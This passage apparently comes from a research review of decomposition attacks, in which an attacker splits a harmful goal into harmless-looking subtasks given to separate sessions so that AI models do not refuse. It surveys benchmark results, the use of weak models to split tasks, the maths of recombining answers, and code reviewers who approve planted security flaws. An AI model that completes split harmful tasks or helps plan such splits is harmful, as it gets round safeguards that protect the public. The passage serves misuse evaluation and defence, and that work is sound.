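The average task has six parts, so small error rates add up. If all parts were equally likely to succeed and independent of each other, full success on 68.3% of tasks would mean that about 94% of parts succeeded, and full success on 42.7% would mean about 87%. Under these assumptions, tasks with more parts should fail more often, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports no consistent relation between the number of parts and success. This is weak evidence either way, because tasks with more parts also differ in other ways.

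The researchers also noted where 198 of GPT-5-mini's failed attempts first went wrong: 28% in the first third of the subtasks, 15% in the middle third, and 57% in the last third. So in more than half of the failures, most of the earlier work was already in place. The benchmark didn't let anyone check the result and repeat the failed step. A patient attacker would do that, so the success rates may understate what he could achieve with the same agents.

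### What DecompBench leaves open

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the strong agents. As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model modified not to refuse. It refused none of them but also completed none, and it passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints, so the whole tasks are hard for a weak model. The researchers did not give it the subtasks, which might be easy enough for a weak model to complete.

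Splitting a task may well make it much easier to complete, because the description of a whole task states only the result the attacker wants, while the subtasks lay out a way to get there. Results from Qwen3-Coder-30B give a rough idea of the size of this effect, since refusals did not hold the model back much. Excluding the tasks it refused, it completed about 21% of the whole tasks and 33% of the split ones. An attacker who could obtain a good list of steps might therefore get some of the benefit without a strong model.

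DecompBench's tasks are also unusually easy to divide, because the researchers built each one from a diagram of dependent steps and used only operations that are harmless by themselves. A test of splitting needs tasks that can be split, but this means that the results apply to divisible tasks and leave open how many harmful projects are divisible. Splitting may help less on tasks that weren't designed for it. The researchers also tested it on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark whose 365 tasks come from collections that weren't designed for splitting. Success rose from 32.6% to 48.5% for GPT-5-mini and from 31.8% to 44.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, far less than the 68 points that both models gained on DecompBench. Part of the difference is that the models refused fewer of MT-AgentRisk's whole tasks, which left less room for improvement.

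GPT-5.6 Sol finished 20 percentage points fewer of the split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 finished 25 points fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the first model in each pair is much more capable. After reading through the agents' work, the researchers attributed this to overthinking. Refusals also seem to have contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused a part of 16.6% of the split tasks, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, which accounts for roughly half of the gap between them. For the two Claude models, refusals account for about a third.

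The rest is execution errors, but some of these may also reflect caution, because the researchers counted a refusal only when the agent explicitly declined. An agent that grew suspicious and stalled until it ran out of steps would have been scored as incapable. A model that is good enough to do the task may also be good enough to notice its purpose, in which case progress in capability would not automatically help attackers. But the researchers ran the larger models only once each, in a single scaffold, which is too little evidence to conclude that stronger models are safer against split tasks.

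### Attacking the finished program

For software, running the finished program to see whether the attack works is a stricter test than any checklist. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) does this with 199 harmful projects, each consisting of three ordinary-looking programming jobs for the same web application. A coding agent gets each job in a fresh session. Together, the three jobs leave a security flaw in the application. An automatic program then starts the application and tries to exploit the flaw, without using a model to judge the result.

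The nine agents, from six companies, refused only twice in all these runs. The share of projects that ended in an exploitable flaw ranged from 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 85.9% for GPT-5.3. When four of the agents also received the same projects as a single open request, Claude mostly refused, GPT mostly wrote safe code, and the share of projects with an exploitable flaw fell to between 0% and 20.4%.

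For each project, the test distinguishes software that runs but is secure from software that no longer compiles or starts. Broken software would suggest that the pieces did not fit together, and it was rare. The four agents from Anthropic and OpenAI never broke the application, and the worst of the others broke it in 13 of 199 projects. Attacks nearly always failed because the agent had written its part in a way that happened to close the security hole.

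As in DecompBench, work carried over from one job to the next through a shared product, here the application's code. The attack did not require the agents to forget the earlier jobs. When they could see the whole conversation, the success rate fell by 22.6 points for GPT-5.3, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and only 2.0 for GPT-5.4. Steinberg and Gal estimate that this effect is about half of the difference between split and open requests, but the drops they report are at most about a third of that difference for the four agents that received both.

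These projects also favour the attacker. Before testing any agent, Steinberg and Gal built a reference version of each project, confirmed that the flaw was exploitable, and discarded about half of the candidates. Their agents were carrying out plans already known to work, which an attacker cannot count on. Steinberg and Gal note that the rates do not apply to programming jobs in general.

The attacker also has to be able to assign work inside the company, and he can't exploit a flaw in the code until the company releases it. Other models, acting as ordinary code reviewers, approved 24.8% of the flawed changes on average. The coding agents typically succeeded 65% of the time, so about 16% of the projects would get through both coding and review if the two rates were independent. Reviewers told to look for attacks approved between 3.0% and 17.6% of the flawed changes.

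Results vary even more between models in *Magnet* (2026), which tested nine models on two scenarios, with twenty runs for every combination. When each part went to a new agent, the average success rate was 37.4%. Splitting made no meaningful difference for some models, which failed either way. *Magnet* claims only that splitting works on some models, but argues that this is reason enough for providers to monitor a customer's activity across many sessions.

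## Does splitting a task well take the expertise the attacker lacks?

In most of the benchmarks, the researchers split the tasks themselves or built tasks they knew would divide well. A real attacker starts with only a goal and has to work out the subtasks. Sceptics argue that writing a good list of subtasks is a large part of knowing how to do the job, so someone who lacks that knowledge couldn't write one.

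### What a good split contains

The gardener's weather station shows how much knowledge goes into such a list. She has to know that it needs a sensor, a power supply, a small computer, a program, a radio link and a housing. She has to know what order to work in, because the choice of battery depends on how often the program takes a reading, and the choice of housing depends on the size of the battery. She also has to know what each part must pass to the next, such as a signal at a voltage the computer can tolerate. Six parts make 15 possible pairs, and she has to know which pairs affect each other, since most don't.

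Finally, she has to notice what is missing from the list. Her readings are of little use unless she knows when the station took them, and a small computer may lose track of the time when its power fails. So she needs a clock, which none of her specialists has any reason to mention.

A missing part is worse than a wrong answer because she never asks anyone about it. Suppose she has a 90% chance of thinking of each of six necessary parts. Her list will then be complete only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Suppose also that specialists are right 90% of the time and that she asks two of them each question. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, so she has a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of getting at least one right answer to every question. When the two disagree, she knows to look further. But if she never thought of the clock, asking twice won't reveal that, and the station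 will lack one even if every answer she gets is correct.

Some gaps are easy to find, such as a missing power supply, because the station won't switch on. But a station without a clock seems to work, and she may collect a month of readings before she realises that she can't match them to dates.

Each part of an attacker's list must also look harmless, which can conflict with getting the work done. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that steps that were neutral in outline could be refused once they contained the real details of the task. An attacker therefore needs to know how the work divides naturally and how to divide it differently where the natural division would reveal his intent.

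Beginners' accounts suggest that working out the steps of a task is an obstacle. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) sorted the written reflections of novices who had tried practice hacking exercises. One category covered not knowing "where to start", and another covered the AI suggesting the next logical step. The categories don't show how common either experience was, but they suggest that some novices lacked a plan and that the AI supplied part of one. However, novices doing an exercise don't have to hide their goal from the model, as an attacker using a strong model would.

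Novices may also ask poor questions even when they aren't hiding their purpose. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), models working alone often did better than novices using them, and the researchers concluded that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could. But the novices may instead have received good answers and overridden them.

### Letting a weak model do the splitting

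An attacker can describe the whole goal to a weak model, which won't refuse, and have it split the task for him. This works only if splitting a task takes less knowledge than carrying it out.

Brown and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on this, at least for exam questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to split biology questions better, then checked whether it had also become better at biology. Without a strong model to consult, its score on three, six or nine parts changed by between +2 and −1 percentage points and never exceeded about 33%. But when they combined the improved splitting with more pieces and had o3 answer them, the score rose from 52.0% to 68.8%. Qwen had become better at getting answers from another model, though it still scored poorly on its own.

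This was the largest gain among the seven strong models. The next largest was about 13 points, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other five changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6. Brown and colleagues changed both the quality and the number of the pieces, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In a separate test with a different pair of models, accuracy rose with the number of pieces, and asking more questions takes patience but not much expertise.

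The small model may have learned to write questions that get answers, and learned little about which parts a biology problem has. Brown and colleagues report that success closely followed the share of sub-questions that the strong model answered rather than refused. The two strong models that had answered the most questions when asked directly, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained the least from the improved splitting. That pattern would be expected if the main benefit was fewer refusals, although these two models also had the least room to improve.

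Jones and colleagues tested splitting by people and by weak models, but on different tasks. For the flawed programs and the explicit images, people chose one way to divide every task in the set. For the break-in scripts and the tweets, the weak model proposed the subtasks. With help from Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B roughly doubled its success rate on the scripts, to 21.5%. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, went from 2.3% to 5.4% (three scripts to seven, out of 130), which could easily be chance.

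Both models did better on the flawed programs, where people had chosen the split, but this doesn't show that people split tasks better than models, because writing a flawed program is a different task from writing a break-in script. Mixtral's advantage over Mistral doesn't show that it split tasks better either, because each model also wrote the final script, and Mixtral was already better at that.

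The subtasks that the weak models proposed were also problems related to the original task rather than actual parts of it. The weak model used the solutions as examples while it wrote the whole script itself, so it could still succeed if it left out a useful one. The gardener's list, by contrast, has to be complete, since the station needs every item on it. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model can generate useful questions, which is easier than listing everything a project needs.

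Jones and colleagues expected that training weak models for this role would make the attack more effective, and Brown's results with o3 support this. Both studies suggest that an attacker can delegate some of the splitting to a model that lacks the knowledge he wants. The model did not have to produce a complete plan in either study.

### Who supplied the expertise in each study?

If someone else did the difficult part for the splitter, an experiment can't support the claim that a novice could split the task. The studies differ a great deal in how much help the splitter received.

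*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested novices on eight hacking tasks that were already divided into steps. Experts had checked that the steps could be completed, and novices were scored by how many they got through. The scores therefore measure how well novices make progress on a sound plan, but not whether they would have found the plan themselves.

Experts often help design these tests. For *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts to develop tests of romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They broke the requests for fraud into a sequence of harmless-looking questions. Expert input makes such tests more realistic about what a competent criminal would ask, but they are then less informative about someone who doesn't know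 what to ask.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* drew on several sources of expertise. The researchers wrote 101 task templates by hand, each with its own diagram of steps. GPT-4o split the tasks using the finished descriptions, without seeing the diagrams, but it had other help. It received information about the simulated company's systems, including the names of files, database tables and users. A dishonest employee might know this information, but an outsider would have to discover it. The researchers also gave GPT-4o detailed instructions on how to divide the tasks, which themselves contained expertise.

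Brown's multiple-choice questions also made splitting easier. Qwen2.5-7B had the four answer options when it wrote its sub-questions, so it could target facts that distinguished the options. It didn't have to put the sub-questions in order or make one fit the next, because each stood alone.

| Study | Who chose the parts | What else the design supplied | What it can say about an unaided novice |
|---|---|---|---|
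| Che and colleagues | Experts checked the steps | A workable route through each task | How far novices get once a plan exists |
| Mai and colleagues | Researchers working with outside experts | A sequence of questions for each fraud | Little about whether a novice would ask them |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | GPT-4o | Divisible tasks, inside information and instructions on splitting | A capable model can split such tasks for someone who knows the systems |
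| Brown and colleagues | A weak model | Four possible answers to each question | A weak model can find useful questions when it knows the possible answers |
| Jones and colleagues, programs and images | People | One way of dividing every task in a set | Very little, since the researchers devised the split |
| Jones and colleagues, scripts and tweets | A weak model | A fixed procedure for using related problems | A weak model can find helpful examples without a complete plan |

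The last row comes closest to the case of an attacker who starts with only a goal. Success rates on the break-in scripts were low, though current weak models would probably do better. Even in that case, the researchers had devised the procedure the models followed.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that current evaluations rely heavily on static benchmarks and that safety research should measure uplift in people. A suitable trial of task splitting would give untrained people a goal and ask them to list the parts, their order and what each part must provide for the next. Experts would then count the omissions. One group could work alone and another with a weak model. The projects could be harmless, like the weather station, so the trial would be safe and fairly cheap. None of the six designs in the table tests splitting this way.

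### Can models plan work they haven't seen before?

Models have become much better at planning, which is one part of splitting a task well. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. Each problem stated the starting position, the goal and the permitted actions, and a program checked whether the proposed plan reached the goal. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

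Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, so that a model could no longer rely on knowing what a truck does. The number of problems solved fell only slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 231, but fell to 152 for GPT-5 and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure. On the four kinds it never recognised, it still solved all but seven of the 141 problems it had solved before, so the strongest model was doing more than recalling familiar puzzles.

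DeepSeek-R1's result matters more for the reply to the sceptics. An attacker could run DeepSeek-R1 himself and describe the whole goal to it, because it is freely available, but it solved about 41% fewer problems without the names. A strong model may plan unfamiliar work well, but the attacker can't safely ask it to plan a harmful project. The gap has probably changed since this test, because newer models of both kinds have come out.

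These problems also leave out the gardener's hardest task, which is discovering that an action is missing or that two parts need to match in a way nobody has written down. The list of permitted actions was complete, and the rules stated exactly what each action required and changed, so a model only had to put the known actions in a workable order.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether models know the structure of specialist work. It gave agents 87 tasks from eight fields, and most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour. The agents worked on each task with and without written procedures from people who knew the field. These procedures covered a type of task and didn't contain the solution to the specific task. Having the procedures raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5%.

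In three of these combinations, the agents also had to write their own procedures before starting. Success fell by 8 to 12 points compared with having no procedures, while the human experts' procedures raised it by 18 to 25 points in the same combinations. If the models had already known how to organise the work, writing procedures should not have hurt them. Some of the loss had other causes, since Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes never opened the procedures they had written, and that writing them took effort away from the task. But they also found procedures that were wrong but written with confidence, the failure a novice would be least able to notice.

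Expert procedures probably help by less than 16.6 points on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the procedures made no measurable difference. Still, all 18 combinations improved, and the models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so even very capable models lacked some knowledge of how specialists work.

### When the structure is public

In *SkillsBench*, expert procedures added 28.8 points in natural science, 18.9 in cybersecurity, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think procedures help most where the models' training data contain little about how the work is done. The natural science tasks took place on a computer, so the 28.8-point gain doesn't measure help with laboratory work. The exact order of the fields is uncertain because there were only 14 tasks in natural science and 7 in cybersecurity.

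*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) found much less benefit from written procedures in hacking. It tested an agent on 15 offensive-security challenges, three times each, with four different amounts of written procedure. The agent passed 35 of 45 attempts (77.8%) with the least text, and up to about 61 times as much produced no statistically significant improvement. With only 45 attempts per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. An agent that already passes 78% also has less to gain than one that passes 30%, as the agents in *SkillsBench* did on cybersecurity tasks. But the high starting score suggests that the agent already knew how to approach this kind of challenge.

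The steps for solving practice challenges of this sort are unusually public, because people publish their solutions, teach the usual order of steps in courses and share the tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without security training can now solve a set of such challenges in under an hour if they can install a coding agent. In fields like this, an attacker who can't split the task himself can find the usual division in a textbook or get it from a weak model that has learned from the same material. Splitting the task does take expertise, but that expertise is widely available, so the need for it offers little protection.

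The sceptical argument is much stronger when outsiders don't know the structure of the task. Specialists may keep it secret, learn it only by working together, or never have written it down because everyone they work with already knows it. A weak model can still produce a plausible list of subtasks, but the attacker has no complete list to compare it with. He may get correct answers to all his questions without learning that he left out a necessary one.

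Many projects are documented in outline but with some details missing, and publishing those details can quickly fill the gaps. In *SkillsBench*, GLM 5.1, a freely available model, completed 32.7% of the tasks alone and 58.4% when given procedures written by experts. With the procedures, it did better than GPT-5.5, a stronger model that completed 51.5% without them in the same scaffold.

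## What is lost when the answers are put back together?

An attacker can list every part of a project, get an answer for each one, and still end up with something that doesn't work. Some answers may be wrong, and others may be right on their own but unsuited to the rest of the project. Wrong answers are the simpler problem because the damage they do can be estimated with basic arithmetic.

### How small errors multiply

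Suppose a project has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that every step is right is pⁿ. At p = 0.9, this is 53% for 6 steps and 12% for 20. A model that gets 90% on a test of separate questions would therefore usually fail at a project made of 20 such questions.

That calculation assumes that nobody checks anything. Now suppose the integrator notices a wrong step with probability d and has it redone, as many times as necessary. A step can be right at the first attempt, or it can be wrong, get noticed and come out right later. If q is the chance that it ends up right, then

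q = p + (1 − p) × d × q

because a redone step has the same prospects as a new one. Solving for q gives

q = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

When p and d are both 0.9, q is about 98.9%. Good checking therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to just over 1%, which makes a large difference over a whole project.

| Steps | No checking | Notices 30% of errors | Notices 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 64% | 94% |
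| 20 | 12% | 22% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2% | 58% |

The number of answers the integrator needs also depends on when he can check them. If he recognised every wrong step immediately, he would need about 22 answers on average to get all 20 steps right. If he can only test the finished product, and can't tell from a failure which step was wrong, he has to start over each time and would need about eight attempts, or 165 answers, on average.

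The formula assumes that errors are independent and that retries take no time or resources, but neither assumption holds in real projects. A model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and half of those are to questions the model never gets right. Then even an integrator who notices every error can raise each step's success rate only to 95%, and 20 such steps will all succeed about 36% of the time.

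Retries also take money and time. If the gardener ruins a circuit board, she has to buy another, and she can't test her rain gauge until it rains. She may also discover a mistake only after she has built other parts around it, and then she has to redo those as well.

Some departures from the assumptions help the integrator, since not every mistake is fatal and errors may cluster in a few hard projects. If nine projects in ten go perfectly and every step of the tenth fails, 90% of steps succeed, but so do 90% of projects. Such differences in difficulty may partly explain why *Hidden in Plain Sight* found no consistent relation between the number of subtasks and success.

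The value of d depends on the integrator's knowledge and on how quickly mistakes become visible. It is often high for software, because faulty programs tend to fail visibly when someone runs them. It is low when a wrong answer looks as plausible as a right one and nothing contradicts it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, which measures AI capabilities, reviewed 63 failed attempts by AI agents. They thought that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, but that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for relevant information.

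### Do models fail at a steady rate?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the multiplication round. They asked how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls below some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), a task can have about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions, yet it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that long projects will stay out of reach because models still make occasional mistakes.

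To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

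The models got worse as they went on, partly because the conversation grew longer. They also made more mistakes in later turns when Sinha and colleagues wrote wrong totals into the record of earlier ones, and more wrong totals led to more mistakes. Very large models handled long, error-free records well but still made more mistakes when the record was full of errors. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this weakness, and removing earlier turns from the record reduced it.

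Splitting a task helps in one way, because a model that sees only one part can't be misled by its mistakes on the others. But whoever combines the answers still has to carry results from one part to the next. If they copy a wrong number into the next question, the answer will be wrong even if the model calculates correctly.

Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps. Without written-out reasoning, none of the four large models they tried got past six additions. These were 2025 models doing simple sums, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is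 necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked for a similar pattern in more realistic work. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A simple model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a person, fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

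The model implies that an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance of completing 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long. Ord took the model's fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because they were better at recovering, though combining results from people of different ability could produce the same curve.

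Ord later changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. On that curve, every model's chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. If this is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life predicts, and worse on short ones.

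Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that no such curve can support this conclusion. In an invented example, half of a set of tasks have a 1% chance of failure at every step, and the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance of failure at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the average among all remaining tasks is only 3%. A curve through all the tasks would make them seem to get safer with each step, even though each task's chance of failure stays the same.

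Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations, because an agent that faces a mix of easy and hard tasks will tend to pass every attempt at some tasks and fail every attempt at others. When Zhao examined repeated runs in an earlier release of METR's data, the results for five leading models suggested a rising failure rate rather than a falling one. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao adds that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty, and that experiments would need to vary the length of the same task to settle the question.

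*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length in 10,664 runs with nine models. A geometric decline, as pⁿ predicts, was the best fit for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed near perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, so a test at a shorter length would not have predicted the drop. The formula is therefore a fair first guess for many tasks, but it may not hold for projects much longer than those tested.

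### Answers that are right on their own

None of this arithmetic covers answers that are right but don't fit together, like the gardener's 5-volt sensor and 3.3-volt computer. Her programmer might also store temperatures in tenths of a degree, a common and sensible practice, so that 21.5 degrees is stored as 215. If whoever writes the display for her phone expects whole degrees, it will show 215 degrees. The same can happen if one answer uses inches and another millimetres, or if one uses summer time and another winter time. One set of instructions may also be written for last year's version of a piece of software, and another for this year's.

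If six parts each had a 90% chance of being right, and the five joins between neighbouring parts each had a 95% chance of holding, the whole would work 41% of the time, compared with 53% if every join were certain to hold. Projects have more joins when distant parts also affect each other.

Hiding the purpose also loses the advice that specialists often volunteer when they know what a job is for. Suppose the gardener, who doesn't know that colour matters, asks the carpenter for a tightly sealed black box without saying that it will hold a thermometer. He builds an excellent one. If he had known about the thermometer, he might have told her that a sealed black box in the sun gets much hotter than the air around it, and suggested a white one with slats.

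The gardener can avoid this by explaining her purpose, but an attacker who explains his risks a refusal. He can state some requirements without revealing the purpose, but only those he already knows matter. He most needs to be warned about problems he hasn't thought of, and the model can't do that unless his prompts reveal what he is making.

Models also perform worse when they receive information in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into fragments that a simulated user revealed one per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

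When Laban and colleagues put all the fragments into a single message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Performance fell much more when the fragments arrived over several messages, because models tended to propose a full solution before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on what they had already written. The best runs got only somewhat worse, but the results became much less predictable. For the same instruction, the gap between a good run and a bad one averaged about 50 points. Two fragments were enough to cause the problem, and it affected the two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as much as the others.

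For two models, Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the information, using four of the six kinds of task.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All fragments in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fragment per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, with everything repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per turn, with everything repeated once at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

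Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. The models did better still if they had never seen the fragments separately, presumably because no earlier guesses influenced their answers.

The fragments in these conversations were pieces of one request, and most meant little alone, whereas the subtasks in a decomposition attack are usually complete questions. Laban and colleagues argue that tests made of self-contained subtasks overestimate how well models do in real conversations. So the 39% drop is closer to the loss from letting the purpose emerge bit by bit than to the loss from splitting a task into complete questions.

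The comparison is more relevant to the integrator, the weak model that joins the answers. It can receive all the answers and the goal in one message, and the results for the single list suggest that it would lose little by getting the answers as fragments. The smallest models lost somewhat more than the others, about 8% to 14%. Laban's tasks were also short, and every conversation ended with enough information to solve the problem, which an attacker can't be sure of having.

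Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the drop to a gap between what the user wants and what the model infers, not to a lack of ability in the models. They also report a method that reduces the loss considerably across several models. If they are right, the problem should shrink for ordinary users. It is less clear that it will shrink for attackers, who create the same gap on purpose.

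### People who saw only a part

Before language models were good enough for such tests, researchers tried dividing intellectual work among people. Their idea, called "factored cognition," was to solve a hard problem through many small contributions from people who each saw only a part of it. They hoped this might let people supervise work too large or difficult for any one of them to follow, a goal unrelated to misuse.

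The research organisation Ought tested a version in which participants judged the separate steps of an argument. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, from January 2020, this could expose some invalid arguments, because an argument for a false claim had to contain an implausible step. But the participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps, but expected it to improve with larger trees of argument, more kinds of evidence and different guidelines.

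The value of d in the checking formula was low and uncertain, even though the checkers were people and the arguments were short. A step that is only slightly wrong can look acceptable to someone who doesn't know how the next step depends on it. False alarms, which the formula leaves out, are also a problem, because an integrator who keeps rejecting right answers wastes retries and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

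In a less formal experiment, groups worked on math problems in relay. In a discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a participant recalled that one problem about prime numbers clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Overall, the groups didn't find the problems easy, and it was unclear whether the relay was the reason.

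The prime test is a good example of a part that can be separated from the larger task with little loss. It takes a number and returns yes or no, the right answer is not in dispute, and the person who writes it gains nothing from knowing what it is for. The thermometer's box had none of these advantages. Ought's difficulties and the relay's mixed results come from small experiments with human volunteers, so they are weak evidence about models, but they suggest that the loss depends heavily on where the task is split.

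### What splitting costs when nobody refuses

The most direct measurement comes from Brown and colleagues, who compared splitting questions with asking them directly. They used the public set of questions about hazardous subjects that strong models almost never refuse. Mixtral-8x22B, the weak model, split the questions and chose the final answers, while GPT-4.1, the strong model, answered the parts. This did worse than asking GPT-4.1 the original questions.

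Splitting a question of this kind therefore has a drawback, which an attacker accepts only to avoid a refusal.

The size of the loss is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 saw the whole problem and chose the answer itself when asked directly, but Mixtral chose the answer when the question was split, so some of the loss may come from a weaker model misreading good replies. If GPT-4.1 had also split the questions and joined the answers, the comparison would have isolated the effect of splitting. Many multiple-choice questions also depend on a single fact, which leaves little to split.

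Another of Brown's experiments gives a rough upper limit on the loss in accuracy. It used 126 easier biology questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model. The split attack got 84% right. A version of Llama altered to stop refusing did better when given the whole questions. It can't have scored more than 100%, so the split attack scored at most 16 points lower, which is a modest loss for an attacker who would otherwise face refusals.

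Splitting a task can also improve the results. In tests by Jones and colleagues, a weak model with no outside help wrote much better tweets for a single reader when it worked in parts. Splitting may keep a model from losing track of its progress on a long job, but splitting a short question about one fact adds chances for error and removes useful context.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as finely as possible and put the answers back together without any errors. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved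 the puzzle with five or six disks, then failed almost completely as the number grew.

In the system, called MAKER, each call to a model chose only one move. The call received only what it needed for that move, not a growing record of earlier moves. Several calls answered the same question, and an ordinary program accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of every alternative, then passed the resulting position on for the next move. The program also threw out replies with warning signs such as a faulty format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have got the reasoning wrong too.

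If a right answer with probability p competes against one wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins the vote is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.9, requiring a lead of three votes raises the accuracy of a step from 90% to 99.86%, and the chance of getting 20 steps right from 12% to 97%. At p = 0.99, a lead of four votes would complete the million-step puzzle without error about 99% of the time. Without voting, a model with that accuracy would typically make an error within about the first hundred moves.

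Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were sufficient. This matters for misuse because a long chain of steps doesn't by itself require a strong model. A short program also joined more than a million answers from models that were never given the whole task, which disproves any general claim that such answers must fail when combined.

Majority voting works much better on individual steps than on whole replies. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over whole replies, each covering many additions, the models could handle only slightly longer sums. A reply with 100 steps has 100 places to go wrong, so few replies will be entirely correct. Voting on every step removes an error before the next step can build on it.

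The puzzle suits this treatment unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues knew how to split it before they began, because each step is one move. A short description of the pegs contains everything relevant to the next move, so no information is lost between calls, and the result of each move is already in the form the next one needs. A program can count votes by checking whether replies name the same move. It never compares a move with a known solution, but agreement can replace that check because the right move is also the most common reply.

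That last condition is essential. If only 40% of replies are right and the rest agree on the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes reduces accuracy to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to 2%. If the gardener asks for a temperature sensor and forgets to say "outdoors", a hundred engineers could all recommend an indoor model. Voting corrects errors that vary between replies, but it makes a shared misunderstanding look like certainty. When a model isn't told the purpose of a question, any misunderstanding is likely to recur across its replies.

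Some parts of a harmful project may resemble the puzzle, with fixed rules, a complete description at every stage and one right answer. An attacker could then use cheap repetition to compensate for a weak model's mistakes. For parts that depend on unstated conditions, the attacker would need to test the result itself or know enough to recognise a bad answer that every model gives. Meyerson and colleagues also took the list of steps as given and did not resolve how a system could split a task well by itself.

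## Why is recombining easier for software than for physical weapons?

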